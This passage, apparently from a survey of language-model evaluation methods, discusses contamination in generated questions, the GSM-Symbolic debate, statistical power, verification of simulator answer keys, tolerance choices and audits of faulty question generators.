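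For their system, Charan and colleagues combine the weather so far, an imperfect seven-day forecast and the weather from the rest of the most similar earlier season. A test could give the model the same information.

### Questions that a language model writes from documents

Many organisations would like to test a model on their own contracts, manuals or reports, for which no simulator exists. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) generates questions from documents the user supplies. Several language models read the documents in sections, write questions and answers, and quote the passages that support each answer. A program then discards question–answer pairs whose quotations don't closely match the document, and merges near-duplicates.

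The tool covers far more subjects than a simulator could, but a language model decides what the right answer is. The other methods in this section leave less to a language model:

| Source | Where the local facts come from | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham and Srikumar | A project invented by a language model and filled with random data | A calculation on the files |
| Xu and colleagues | Sampled simulator settings | A simulator, with a language model's interpretation |
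| Crop example | Real soil and weather records | A simulator |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | Real documents | A language model |

The check on quotations catches passages that the language model invented, but not genuine passages that fail to support the answer. Shashidhar and colleagues therefore had twenty trained annotators examine about 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each. The annotators judged about 85% of the questions valid, meaning clear and sensible, answerable from the document and supported by their quotations. The rate depended on which model wrote the questions, and reached 96% for o3-mini. But o3-mini's questions were also among the least varied, so choosing the model with the highest rate of valid questions can narrow what the test covers.

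If 15% of the questions are faulty, a difference of a few points between two strong models may be due more to those faults than to ability. RIKER, the document test from the first section, avoids this problem because its documents are generated from facts chosen beforehand, but the drawback is that the documents are invented.

Shashidhar and colleagues also used their tool to imitate seven subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, starting from a few Wikipedia pages for each. This cost less than $15 in total. The new questions ranked eight models in the same order as the originals, which is good evidence that both sets measure something similar. All the models scored lower on the new questions, which Shashidhar and colleagues conclude are harder. Wrong answer keys could also explain some of the drop, since they can easily lower scores without changing the order.

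## What a fresh question rules out about memorisation

Templates, simulators and invented datasets can all produce questions that nobody has published. That is meant to secure premise 1, that the model cannot have met this question or its answer. But a model can prepare for a test without seeing any of its questions, much as a pupil can revise from past papers. From the pulley template, it could learn four different things:

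| What the model has learned | Example | Does a new seed rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact instance | Masses of 12 and 8 kg go with 1.96 m/s² | Yes, if the template has enough instances |
| The answer | 3.27 m/s² is the most common answer | Usually |
| The solution method | a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂) | No |
| The generator's habits | The heavier mass always comes first | No |

The pulley template has only 190 instances, which is too few to rule out memorisation. If a developer trains a model on 1,000 questions drawn at random from them, the chance that a particular instance never comes up is (189/190)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%, so nearly every question on a "fresh" test would be a repeat. If the masses could take values in tenths of a kilogram, there would be 18,145 instances, and the same training would cover only about 5% of them.

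A new seed usually changes the answer too, but in DiscoverPhysics it changes only the noise, and the hidden law stays the same. Answers to yes-or-no questions also repeat across instances, because only two answers are possible.

Every seed produces a question with the same solution method, so a model may already have learned the method even if the question is new. A model that has learned the pulley formula can solve ordinary pulley problems, and a high score correctly reflects this. The score is misleading if the evaluator reports it as general skill in mechanics.

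The generator's questions contain patterns that don't hold for the subject as a whole. In the pulley template, a model can always get the sign right by subtracting the second mass from the first. The shortcut filter in Sim2Reason creates a less obvious pattern, because it keeps only questions in which every part of the scene matters. A model trained on these questions could learn to use everything a question mentions, which is a bad rule for real problems.

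### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, October 2024) is the best-known attempt to detect memorisation with templates. The researchers took 100 test questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems, and turned them into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 new versions of each question and tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

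On the original questions, 21 of the 25 models scored above the middle of their scores on the new sets. Changing only the names made little difference to the average, but changing the numbers lowered it. Memorised answers would produce this pattern, because the right answer stays the same when a name changes but not when a number does. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also concluded more broadly that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

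Critics have offered two other explanations, chance and harder arithmetic. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) argues that the variation between sets that surprised Mirzadeh and colleagues is about what chance would produce. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 82.1% on the new sets. If it has that chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or about 3.8 questions. The best and worst of 50 such sets should then differ by about 17 questions, and the actual difference was around 15.

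Chance doesn't explain why the average fell, but larger numbers might. In one question about a child's toys, the original total is 62, but the template draws a total between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. From tests of simple addition, the ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all the sums in this question correctly 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's 5.9-point drop in score. For Llama-3-8B, however, the same calculation gives a difference of only 0.8 points, and both estimates come from a single template.

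*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the experiment with 20 of the models. Its analysis does not treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent questions. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers overall, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them close to the originals. Allowing for this removed half of the remaining significant results.

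These results don't rule out memorisation in the other models. The comparison uses only 100 original questions. For a model that gets 85% of them right, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a few memorised answers could easily go unnoticed. Contamination remains plausible for some of the 2024 models, but GSM-Symbolic is weak evidence for it.

### When irrelevant details aren't irrelevant

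Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether models rely on a pattern in how questions are written. Nearly every number in a school word problem is needed for the answer, so they added details that shouldn't affect it. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Scores fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

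*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added details were never released, so Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. Scores again fell sharply, but GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the new details as irrelevant. In one rejected detail, three of a player's three-point baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the total. On the 117 questions that passed this check, scores fell by at most 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

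The check may have favoured the models. If language models tend to treat the same irrelevant details as relevant, a language model auditing the questions will remove those that would reveal this error. A second audit, by Opus 4.6, kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the two auditors often disagreed. But the drop disappeared under either audit, and the rejected examples are ambiguous enough that people might disagree about them too.

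School arithmetic questions no longer reveal much about leading models. Deveci and colleagues found that even Qwen3.5-4B, with only four billion parameters, answers 95.7% of GSM8K questions correctly. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes only that current models handle elementary arithmetic robustly, which doesn't establish that they can reason about harder subjects.

### Inconsistency without memorisation

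Leading models still make mistakes on easy questions, including ones they can't have memorised. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark released in November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions that most people can answer. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with a starting question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the variants change the wording, objects or layout.

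The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and each gave at least one correct response in every family. But when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged only 85.8%.

Memorisation isn't needed to explain much of this fall, because the models can answer these kinds of question but don't do so every time. A model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will give four correct responses in a row only 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴ = 0.885).

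Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that solves one picture puzzle and fails a close variant may simply have misread the second picture.

A model that solves a well-known question but fails a new version made from a template may not have memorised the original. Humanity's First Exam shows that models are also inconsistent on questions that were new when they took the test. To detect memorisation, an evaluator has to compare average scores on questions that may have leaked with average scores on equally difficult questions that can't have leaked. Humanity's First Exam was not designed for this comparison. It kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, so the starting questions may be harder for those models than the variants are.

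### Training on the generator

If a developer trains a model on a generator's questions, new seeds offer little protection. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained several models on about 6,400 questions from Sim2Reason and on no real physics problems (one model, Qwen3-30B, had half as many training steps as the others). The models practised by trial and error, with a reward for each correct answer. The table gives their scores on new Sim2Reason questions and on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad:

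| Model | New generated questions, before → after (%) | Olympiad mechanics, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.8 → 12.5 | 5.7 → 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 → 16.3 | 10.7 → 15.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.0 → 17.0 | 16.1 → 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.9 → 21.9 | 19.8 → 25.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.8 → 17.4 | 35.6 → 40.0 |

The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model more than doubled its score on the generated questions. Its olympiad score rose by 5.4 points, or about four problems, which would be weak evidence on its own. But all five models improved on the olympiad problems and on 512 mechanics problems from an Indian textbook.

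The improvement on generated questions can mislead an evaluator in the same way as contamination, even though the test questions were not in the training data. After training on the generator, Qwen2.5-32B scores 21.9% on the generated questions, compared with 14.8% for Qwen3-30B, which was not trained on it. On the olympiad problems, Qwen3-30B is ahead by 35.6% to 25.2%. Someone who saw only the generated test results, and didn't know which model had trained on the generator, would pick the wrong model as better at olympiad physics.

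By practice, I mean that a model gets better at applying what it already knows to a particular kind of question.

Two results support this reading. Qwen3-30B's responses grew longer as its accuracy rose, so some of the gain may come from learning to work for longer. Training the 3B model on ordinary mathematics problems raised its olympiad score from 5.7% to 10.0%, more than half the gain from the physics questions. That part of the improvement may have little to do with physics.

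The gains depended on the content of the questions, which suggests that the models learned from them. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the 3B model without first filtering out questions that allow shortcuts, its olympiad score was 7.1%, compared with 13.2% when they used the filter. The format was the same in both cases, so practice with the format can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-32B also improved on a problem that Sim2Reason can't currently simulate, about a rocket leaving a planet near a star. It solved the problem in none of eight attempts before training and in four of eight afterwards.

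The training may also have made the models better at recalling problems they had already seen. The olympiad problems date from 1967 to 2025, and many must have been online when the models were first trained. The 32B model also improved from 78.4% to 82.8% on MATH-500, but Wu and colleagues had found that a related Qwen2.5 model could complete many of that benchmark's questions from memory. Practice probably explains most of the improvement on the generated questions, but the effect of the filter suggests that the models also learned some physics.

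To test how far such gains extend, Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on debate questions from ArgGYM, using different seeds for training and testing. The model's success rate on new instances rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. It improved by 29.6 points on combinations of task and level absent from training, and by 32.2 points on levels beyond those used in training. On 13 outside benchmarks, however, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 5.4.

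Some of the gains on outside benchmarks came from the trained model running out of tokens less often. This happened on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, which showed the largest gain. Among the GPQA Diamond questions that both versions finished, the gain was only 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The model had therefore learned more than a list of instances, but most of what it learned was useful only within ArgGYM. After training, it scored 52.7% on the benchmark's fixed test set, while the untrained Qwen3.5-27B scored 39.3%. Scores on generated tests are hard to compare unless we know which models trained on the generator, and companies rarely disclose this.

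### An experiment with public and private seeds

A particle physicist is using PARAMETR-Bench to test whether models score higher on questions that have leaked into their training data. The framework generates data-analysis tasks, such as estimating the universe's expansion rate from the light of simulated galaxies. The physicist has published one set of seeds, along with the data they generate, and kept another set private. Both sets come from the same generator at the same difficulty, so if future models do better on the public set, its data probably entered their training.

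Four models were tested on both sets in May 2026. Their scores provide a baseline, since one set might be easier than the other. The physicist plans to repeat the comparison after about a year, when newer models could have been trained on the published data. No results from newer models seem to have appeared yet.

The comparison can detect memorised instances and answers, but not knowledge of the method or of patterns in the generator's questions. A model trained on thousands of other PARAMETR-Bench tasks would improve equally on the public and fresh sets, leaving no gap between its scores. Finding no gap could also mean that no developer trained on the published data. An evaluator could rule out that explanation by training an open-weight model on the public set and checking whether a gap appears.

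The experiment may also be too small. Suppose a model scores 70% on the public set and 60% on the private set. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of independent right-or-wrong questions needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

The two numbers in the first bracket are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Each run in May had only 16 task instances, from four tasks with four seeds each. With 16 right-or-wrong questions per set, the margin of error on the difference would be about 33 points either way.

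PARAMETR-Bench gives partial credit, which reduces the number of instances needed. If scores on individual instances have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 98 instances per set would be enough, which is still six times as many as in the May runs.

### Why 1,900 criteria are not 1,900 questions

Each run also involved about 1,900 yes-or-no criteria, but the roughly 119 criteria for each instance tend to be met or missed together, so they provide less evidence than 1,900 independent criteria would. For example, each galaxy's redshift (the stretching of its light to longer wavelengths) may have its own criterion. A model that misidentifies a feature in the light can get every redshift wrong, along with the expansion rate it calculates from them.

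The standard correction divides the number of criteria by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of criteria per instance and ρ is the correlation between two criteria in the same instance:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 276 |
| 0.2 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 16 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 brings the total below the 353 needed. At a correlation of 1, the criteria provide no more information than the 16 instances.

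### Scoring over many seeds

A score from one seed can be misleading. In a single-seed PARAMETR-Bench pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% with 10 rounds and 65% with 15. Chance is the simpler explanation for the drop, though the extra rounds might have hurt performance. Running several seeds and repeating some of them would show how much the score varies between instances and how much it varies between attempts at the same instance.

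An evaluator comparing scores on public and private seeds mainly needs more seeds, because both sets use the same templates and differences between templates largely cancel out. Estimating how well a model handles a subject requires more templates.

Suppose a model's average success rate is 80%, but its rates on individual templates have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 100 templates and 50 instances each, as in GSM-Symbolic, the standard error of the average is about 2.5 points. Doubling the number of instances per template barely changes it. Spreading the same 5,000 questions over 200 templates, with 25 instances each, lowers it to about 1.8 points.

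To measure reliability, an evaluator can also report the share of templates that a model solves on every seed. This figure means little without the number of seeds. A model that is right 98% of the time, with errors at random, would solve 92% of templates on every seed if each template had four seeds, but only 36% if each had fifty.

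## When a simulator's output is the right answer

A new seed produces a new question, but the stored answer can still be wrong, which would break premise 2 of the argument (a correct key). A simulator returns a number for every scene, including scenes that it handles badly. Before using the number as a key, an evaluator needs to know three things:

- whether the program solves its equations accurately
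- whether the equations describe the real system
- whether the wording describes the situation that the program simulated

Engineers call the first of these verification and the second validation. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) gives the definitions adopted by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Verification means determining that a program accurately represents its developer's description of the model and the model's solution. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. *On Validating an Astrophysical Simulation Code* repeats a shorter version, in which verification is "solving the equations right" and validation is "solving the right equations".

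In our example of 12 and 8 kg masses on an ideal pulley, a simulator that gives an acceleration of 1.962 m/s² has solved the equations correctly. Two real weights would accelerate a little more slowly because a real pulley has mass and friction, so the equations are only approximate for them. If the program simulated a heavy pulley while the question describes an ideal one, the answer key would be wrong however accurate the simulation was. The next section covers faults of this kind.

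Many questions can be answered without validating the simulator against the real world. If the wording specifies an ideal pulley and g = 9.81 m/s², the correct answer follows from those assumptions and doesn't need to be compared with a real pulley. The same is true of questions about the worlds with altered gravity. Validation matters when a question is about something real, such as the maize harvest on a particular field.

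### Halving the time step

A shorter time step normally gives a more accurate result. On our ideal pulley, each mass should move 0.981 m in the first second. A simple simulator that updates the velocity and then uses the new velocity for the whole step gets slightly too much:

| Time step (s) | Distance after 1 second (m) | Error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.9859 | 0.0049 |
| 0.0025 | 0.9835 | 0.0025 |

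Halving the step size halves the error, so the difference between the two runs' results is as large as the error remaining in the second. An evaluator could therefore estimate the error from the two runs without knowing the right answer.

In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov compared five physics engines, including their own, MuJoCo. For each engine, they used a run with a time step of 1/64 of a millisecond as the reference. They lengthened the step, up to 32 milliseconds, and measured how far the simulated objects strayed from the reference.

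Comparing an engine's results with its own results at shorter time steps measures only whether the engine is self-consistent. Erez and colleagues note that some gaming engines add artificial damping to keep a simulation stable, or leave out Coriolis forces, which affect objects moving within a rotating system. Such an engine's results can converge on a wrong answer as the steps get shorter.

The time step can also be too short. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (Abderezaei, Nechyporenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that calculates velocity by dividing the change in position by the time step. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring values near 10 m are about a millionth of a metre apart. With a one-millisecond step, rounding can therefore put the velocity off by up to about 0.001 m/s, and halving the step doubles that error.

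*Astrophysical Validation* (2018) notes that for some problems in fluid dynamics, it is hard to show that the results converge at all as the grid is refined. In a turbulent flow, for example, a finer grid can produce small eddies that the coarser grid couldn't represent.

### Conserved quantities and exact solutions

In a closed system without friction, total energy stays constant, so any drift in a simulation reveals an error even if nobody knows the right answer. *Dojo* (2022), which introduces a rival to the physics engine MuJoCo, reports that MuJoCo's energy or momentum drifted in every scenario tested. Dojo conserved momentum almost exactly, and its energy fluctuated only within narrow limits. *Survey of Rigid Body Simulation with Extended Position Based Dynamics* (2023) found that the energy of spinning objects rose in the Unity engine and fell in Havok. If a question asks for a spinning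 object's speed, Unity could therefore give an answer that is too high and Havok one that is too low.

But energy can balance even in a simulation of the wrong system. Suppose the pulley is a solid disc and the program leaves out its rotation. By the time each mass has moved 1 m, gravity has supplied 4 × 9.81 = 39.24 joules, and the program gives all of it to the two masses as kinetic energy. The total is right, but some of that energy should have gone into spinning the pulley. Friction and motors also make this check harder to use, because the evaluator has to track the energy they remove or add.

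Another check is to run the simulator on problems with known solutions. Abderezaei and colleagues built seven such tests. In six, a cube or a complicated rabbit-shaped object slides against friction, spins without friction or moves down a slope, and a formula gives the correct motion. In the seventh, a rod pushes a box, and the reference solution is an approximation that holds only for slow pushing. Each test lasts ten simulated seconds, long enough for small errors to build up.

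The answer key also depends on the engine's settings, so reproducing it requires a record of those settings as well as the engine's name. In Abderezaei and colleagues' tests, MuJoCo needed 50 rounds of calculation per step for its contact forces to converge, while ten were enough for their own method.

Exact solutions are of limited use because they exist mostly for simple scenes, and evaluators mostly simulate complicated ones. A test with a frictionless block, for example, never runs the friction code. Erez and colleagues doubt that success on simple systems carries over to systems with many simultaneous contacts, where most of the numerical difficulty lies.

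### Manufactured solutions

When no exact solution exists, an engineer can choose the answer first and change the problem to fit it. *A verified and validated moving domain CFD solver* (2023), a paper on simulating blood flow, describes this as a common way to verify code.

Suppose a simulator handles a 1 kg mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, with some damping. Its position x obeys

x″ = −x³ − x′ + F(t)

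where x′ is the velocity, x″ is the acceleration and F is an outside force that we can choose. The equation is hard to solve for most forces. So we decide that the solution will be x = t², which means that x′ = 2t and x″ = 2. Putting these into the equation gives the force we need:

F(t) = 2 + 2t + t⁶

We start the mass at rest at x = 0, apply this force in the simulator and check whether the mass is at 1 m after one second and 4 m after two. As the time step shrinks, the error should shrink at the rate theory predicts for the numerical method. If a programmer had left out the damping term, the error would stop shrinking, because the simulator would be solving a different equation.

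Sandia National Laboratories' *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* says this procedure can expose any coding mistake that changes how fast the error shrinks. Krueger, Mousseau and Hassan's *Local Truncation Error-Informed Code Verification* notes that it doesn't identify mistakes of the same order as the numerical method. For example, if a simple simulator accidentally uses the force from the previous step, the resulting error halves whenever the step halves, just like the simulator's ordinary error, so the code looks correct but is less accurate than it should be.

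A smooth solution such as x = t² also leaves the collision code untested. And because we invented the force, the test can't show whether real springs follow the equation.

### A second simulator

An evaluator can also build the same scene in an independent simulator. If the results differ, at least one is wrong, but the evaluator can't tell which from the comparison alone. Agreement is harder to interpret because both programs may make the same mistake. When Erez and colleagues compared their five engines, Havok and PhysX both ignored Coriolis forces, so they could have agreed on a wrong answer.

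Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, accept that code comparisons may help with verification, but would run better checks first. They call the use of code comparisons for validation "improper and dangerous". That seems right, since two programs that share a false assumption about the world will agree even if both were carefully written.

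No physics engine is an obvious standard for checking the others. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (2018) cites several comparisons in which no engine was best at every task, and found little research comparing engines with real measurements.

A question generator's engine needs to be checked more than once. Oberkampf and Trucano stress that verification and validation can assess only the cases tested, and a generator may produce thousands of scenes that nobody has looked at. A program can easily rerun each question with half the time step and discard those whose answers change too much.

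### When a formula overrides the simulator

*Apple-π* (July 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether video-generation models follow the laws of mechanics. Of its 400 cases, 243 come from Nvidia's Isaac Sim simulator. Where an exact formula exists, as for a thrown ball or an ideal collision, the benchmark uses the formula's value as the answer key and the simulator's output only to diagnose problems. Reviewers checked the simulated cases and replaced the velocity label in 10 of them (about 4%) with the theoretical value. Those scenes were simple enough for a formula to show the error, but scenes without a formula may contain similar errors that this check can't find.

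The rule works only if the formula's assumptions match the scene. For example, the usual formula for a thrown ball ignores air resistance, so if the question includes air resistance, the simulator may be right and the formula wrong. If the two disagree, that is a reason to check the scene before changing the answer key.

The rule is also unsuitable when the tested model can use the simulator. For example, in the PhysMent scene with the spinning disc, the disc has one mass in the question and another in the simulator. The evaluator has to repair the scene, because changing the answer key would leave the two masses in conflict.

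### Where chaotic motion defeats the key

In chaotic motion, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome completely. If the lighter mass on our pulley can swing from side to side, for example, its path can become chaotic. Suppose that differences grow tenfold every two seconds (an invented rate) and that the simulator starts with an error of a millionth of a metre:

| Time | Error | Error if the simulator starts ten times more accurate |
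|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1 cm | 1 mm |
| 10 seconds | 10 cm | 1 cm |
| 12 seconds | 1 m | 10 cm |

If the checker allows an error of 5 cm, the simulator's answer can serve as the answer key for a little over nine seconds. With a simple method, making the simulator ten times more accurate takes about ten times as many steps and extends that limit by only two seconds.

The question still has a right answer after 12 seconds, because the masses and the starting position determine the motion exactly, but the stored number is no longer that answer. A model that wrote the correct equations and solved them with its own program would probably get a different number, and the checker would mark it wrong.

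An evaluator can find such questions by running the scene again with half the time step, and once more with a tiny change to the starting position. If either run changes the answer by more than a small fraction of the tolerance, the question should be about an earlier moment. These checks are especially useful for scenes with several collisions, like the Sim2Reason question about two blocks on a spring, because a small difference can decide whether or where two objects meet. *Predictable behavior during contact simulation* compares four engines on whether small changes at the start lead to predictable changes in the result.

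Some quantities are predictable even when the exact path isn't. Without friction, the total energy after a minute is the same as at the start, and an average over a long run may hardly depend on the exact starting position. This is why climate scientists can study average temperatures decades ahead, although nobody can forecast the weather on a given day that far ahead.

### Choosing the tolerance and the parameters together

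Simulated answers are approximate, so the checker has to accept responses that are close to the answer key. Prabhudesai and colleagues chose their 5% tolerance for this reason. But with a tolerance, the checker can also accept answers based on incorrect physics, as it would with the light box on the cart.

Suppose the masses of 12 and 8 kg hang over a pulley that is a solid disc of mass M, with a rope that doesn't slip. The correct acceleration is

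a = g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂ + M/2)

A model that ignores the pulley's inertia leaves out M/2 and always gets 1.962 m/s²:

| Mass of pulley | Correct acceleration (m/s²) | Error from ignoring inertia | Result with 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 1.914 | 2.5% | Marked correct |
| 4 kg | 1.784 | 10% | Marked wrong |

With the lighter pulley, the checker can't distinguish a model that accounts for the pulley's rotation from one that ignores it. Ignoring the rotation makes the calculated acceleration too high by a fraction M/(2(m₁ + m₂)). For masses that add up to 20 kg, the pulley must weigh more than 2 kg for a 5% tolerance to expose the mistake. If the generator draws two different masses from 1 to 20 kg, their total is at most 39 kg, so a 4 kg pulley is just heavy enough to expose the mistake for every pair.

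Whether a mistake passes also depends on which quantity the question asks for. Suppose we keep the 4 kg pulley but ask how fast the masses are moving after each has travelled 1 m. Speed after a fixed distance is proportional to the square root of the acceleration, so an acceleration that is 10% too high gives a speed only 4.9% too high, and the same mistake now passes.

An evaluator could instead use a stricter tolerance. In the example with a time step of 0.005 seconds, the simulator's distance was off by 0.5%. A tolerance of 1% would allow that error and still catch the mistake with the 1 kg pulley. It would also leave less room for harmless rounding by the model, so the evaluator should specify in the question how many digits to keep.

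The tolerance therefore has to be larger than the simulator's error plus normal rounding, and smaller than the effect of any mistake the question is meant to detect. If no value meets both conditions, the evaluator has to change the parameters, ask for a different quantity or improve the simulation. The tolerance also needs some margin, because an error in the answer key can bring a wrong answer within range. If a mistake makes an answer 5.5% too high and the key is itself 1% too high, the two differ by only about 4.5%.

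A percentage tolerance also works badly when the true value is near zero. A block on a spring may reach 1 m/s but be moving at only 0.01 m/s at the moment in question. A simulator error of 0.002 m/s would be negligible at full speed, but here it is 20% of the true value, and a correct response would fail. A fixed tolerance, such as 0.01 m/s, would avoid this, but it would also accept an answer of zero. Asking about another moment may be better.

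A generous tolerance can also hide bad wording. If the program simulates a 1 kg pulley but the question describes it as ideal, the right answer to the question is 1.962 and the answer key is 1.914. With a tolerance of 5%, the checker accepts the right answer and nobody notices the fault. If the generator later picks a 4 kg pulley, the checker will reject every correct response.

### Comparing the model with the world

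Validating a simulator means comparing its results with measurements that its developers didn't use to set its parameters (calibration). As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, a model can be numerically perfect and still leave out an important process, and adjusting its parameters may hide the gap. If developers tune a crop model to the harvests of 2015 to 2019, a good match for those years is little evidence of how well it would predict the 2020 harvest.

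Oberkampf and Trucano also warn that errors can cancel out and make a model look valid. Suppose a real pulley is a 1 kg disc without friction, and our simulator ignores its inertia but includes 0.957 newtons of friction. For masses of 12 and 8 kg, the simulator gives the right acceleration, 1.914 m/s². For 11 and 10 kg, it gives 0.422 m/s² instead of 0.456, which is 7.6% too low. If we had tested only the first pair, we would have wrongly trusted the simulator, and a generator that varies the masses would soon produce wrong answer keys.

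Measurements are not always accurate enough to serve as answer keys. *Apple-π* measures friction for its real-world videos by tilting a surface until an object slides, with a stated precision of ±0.05. On a 30° slope with a friction coefficient of 0.4, that uncertainty changes the expected acceleration by about 28% in either direction. A simulator would give a much more precise answer, but only for a block whose friction coefficient is exactly 0.4.

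### Models that scientists dispute

The right equations for a pulley are known, so an evaluator only has to include the relevant parts, but scientists disagree about which processes to include in models of epidemics, climate and crops, and how to represent them. Oberkampf and Trucano write that nobody can meaningfully validate most of the models used in operations research, such as those of national economies and military conflicts. They describe similar problems with models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste. These arise partly because little is known about conditions underground.

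Here is a simple example. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.2 others if nobody were immune, which is the figure in one of the influenza questions from Xu and colleagues. Nobody is immune at first, and people don't change their behaviour. Let z be the share of people who eventually catch the disease:

| Assumption | Equation | Share infected |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally susceptible | z = 1 − e^(−2.2z) | 84% |
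| Susceptibility varies widely (exponential distribution) | z = 1 − 1/(1 + 2.2z) | 55% |

In the second model, the most susceptible people catch the disease first, so the epidemic runs out of easily infected people sooner. Each answer correctly solves its own model's equations, so shorter time steps or better code can't settle which is closer to the truth. An answer key of 84% could be wrong about the actual epidemic even if the model was solved correctly.

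A question about what happens "according to this model" is fair if the test states the model's assumptions or gives access to the simulator. Given the first set of assumptions, 84% is correct and a response of 55% is a mistake. Naming a model without supplying either is less fair, because the system being tested has to recall or guess the settings. The evaluator should report the score as skill in working with the model, since a system could do well on such questions and still be poor at forecasting real epidemics.

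Xu and colleagues give the tested systems access to the simulators, but their published climate and influenza questions ask for the "expected" change or a forecast without saying that the answer depends on one model. One question is about warming in Syktyvkar, Russia, between 2006 and 2040. The reference answer is 0.29°C, which counts as "modest" under the question's definition (0.2 to 1.0°C). This figure comes from an emulator, a fast program trained to imitate larger climate models. If another model gave a result 0.1°C lower, the correct label would be "negligible".

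The influenza emulator includes randomness, so repeated runs with the same settings produce different epidemics. But the reference answers give the size of the peak only as a median, such as 2,234 people in hospital. A range would be more informative, even if the answer is only meant to describe this one model.

For a question about the real world, an evaluator can run several independently developed models on the same inputs and store the range of their results as the answer key. In the epidemic example, that range would be 55% to 84%. The checker could accept any single figure within it, but would then accept some answers that come from faulty reasoning. Alternatively, the question could ask for a range, and the checker could compare both ends with the stored ones. A response of "0% to 100%" would then not earn full marks.

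The truth may still lie outside the range, because the models can share a mistake. Both epidemic models assume that people carry on as normal. If many stayed at home once the hospitals began to fill, the share infected could be well below 55%. Adding more models helps only if they differ in the assumptions that affect the answer.

Another option is to ask only about results on which the models agree. For the question about two fertiliser plans, an evaluator could run both plans through several crop models and keep the question only if the same plan does clearly better in all of them. The exact yields could differ without changing the correct answer. But this removes questions on which the crop models disagree, so a high score on the rest wouldn't show that the model being tested can handle scientific disagreement.

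For past events, the evaluator can sometimes use the recorded harvest or number of hospital patients as the answer key, which then doesn't depend on any model. However, those records may already be in the training data, so a question with a more trustworthy key may be less novel.

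## Faults in question generators and how audits find them

Programming mistakes can make an answer key wrong even when the formula is exact or the simulator is accurate. Generated answers are often considered "correct by construction" because a program computes each one from the same details it puts into the question. In *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) tested this assumption by auditing two public collections of question generators, Reasoning Gym (the library with the leg-counting task) and SynLogic (logic puzzles for training models). They confirmed serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators.

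### Where the faults arise

The audit found mistakes at every step, from sampling a question's details to scoring the response:

| Step | Defect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | SynLogic's futoshiki generator chooses inequality signs at random | Most puzzles contradict their stored solution |
| Answer code | Reasoning Gym's syllogism checker omits a rule of logic | Some invalid arguments count as valid |
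| Wording | Reasoning Gym's task on powers omits the brackets around negative numbers | Some questions ask for a different number from the stored one |
| Scoring code | A Reasoning Gym scorer converts text to true or false incorrectly | Every nonempty response gets full marks |

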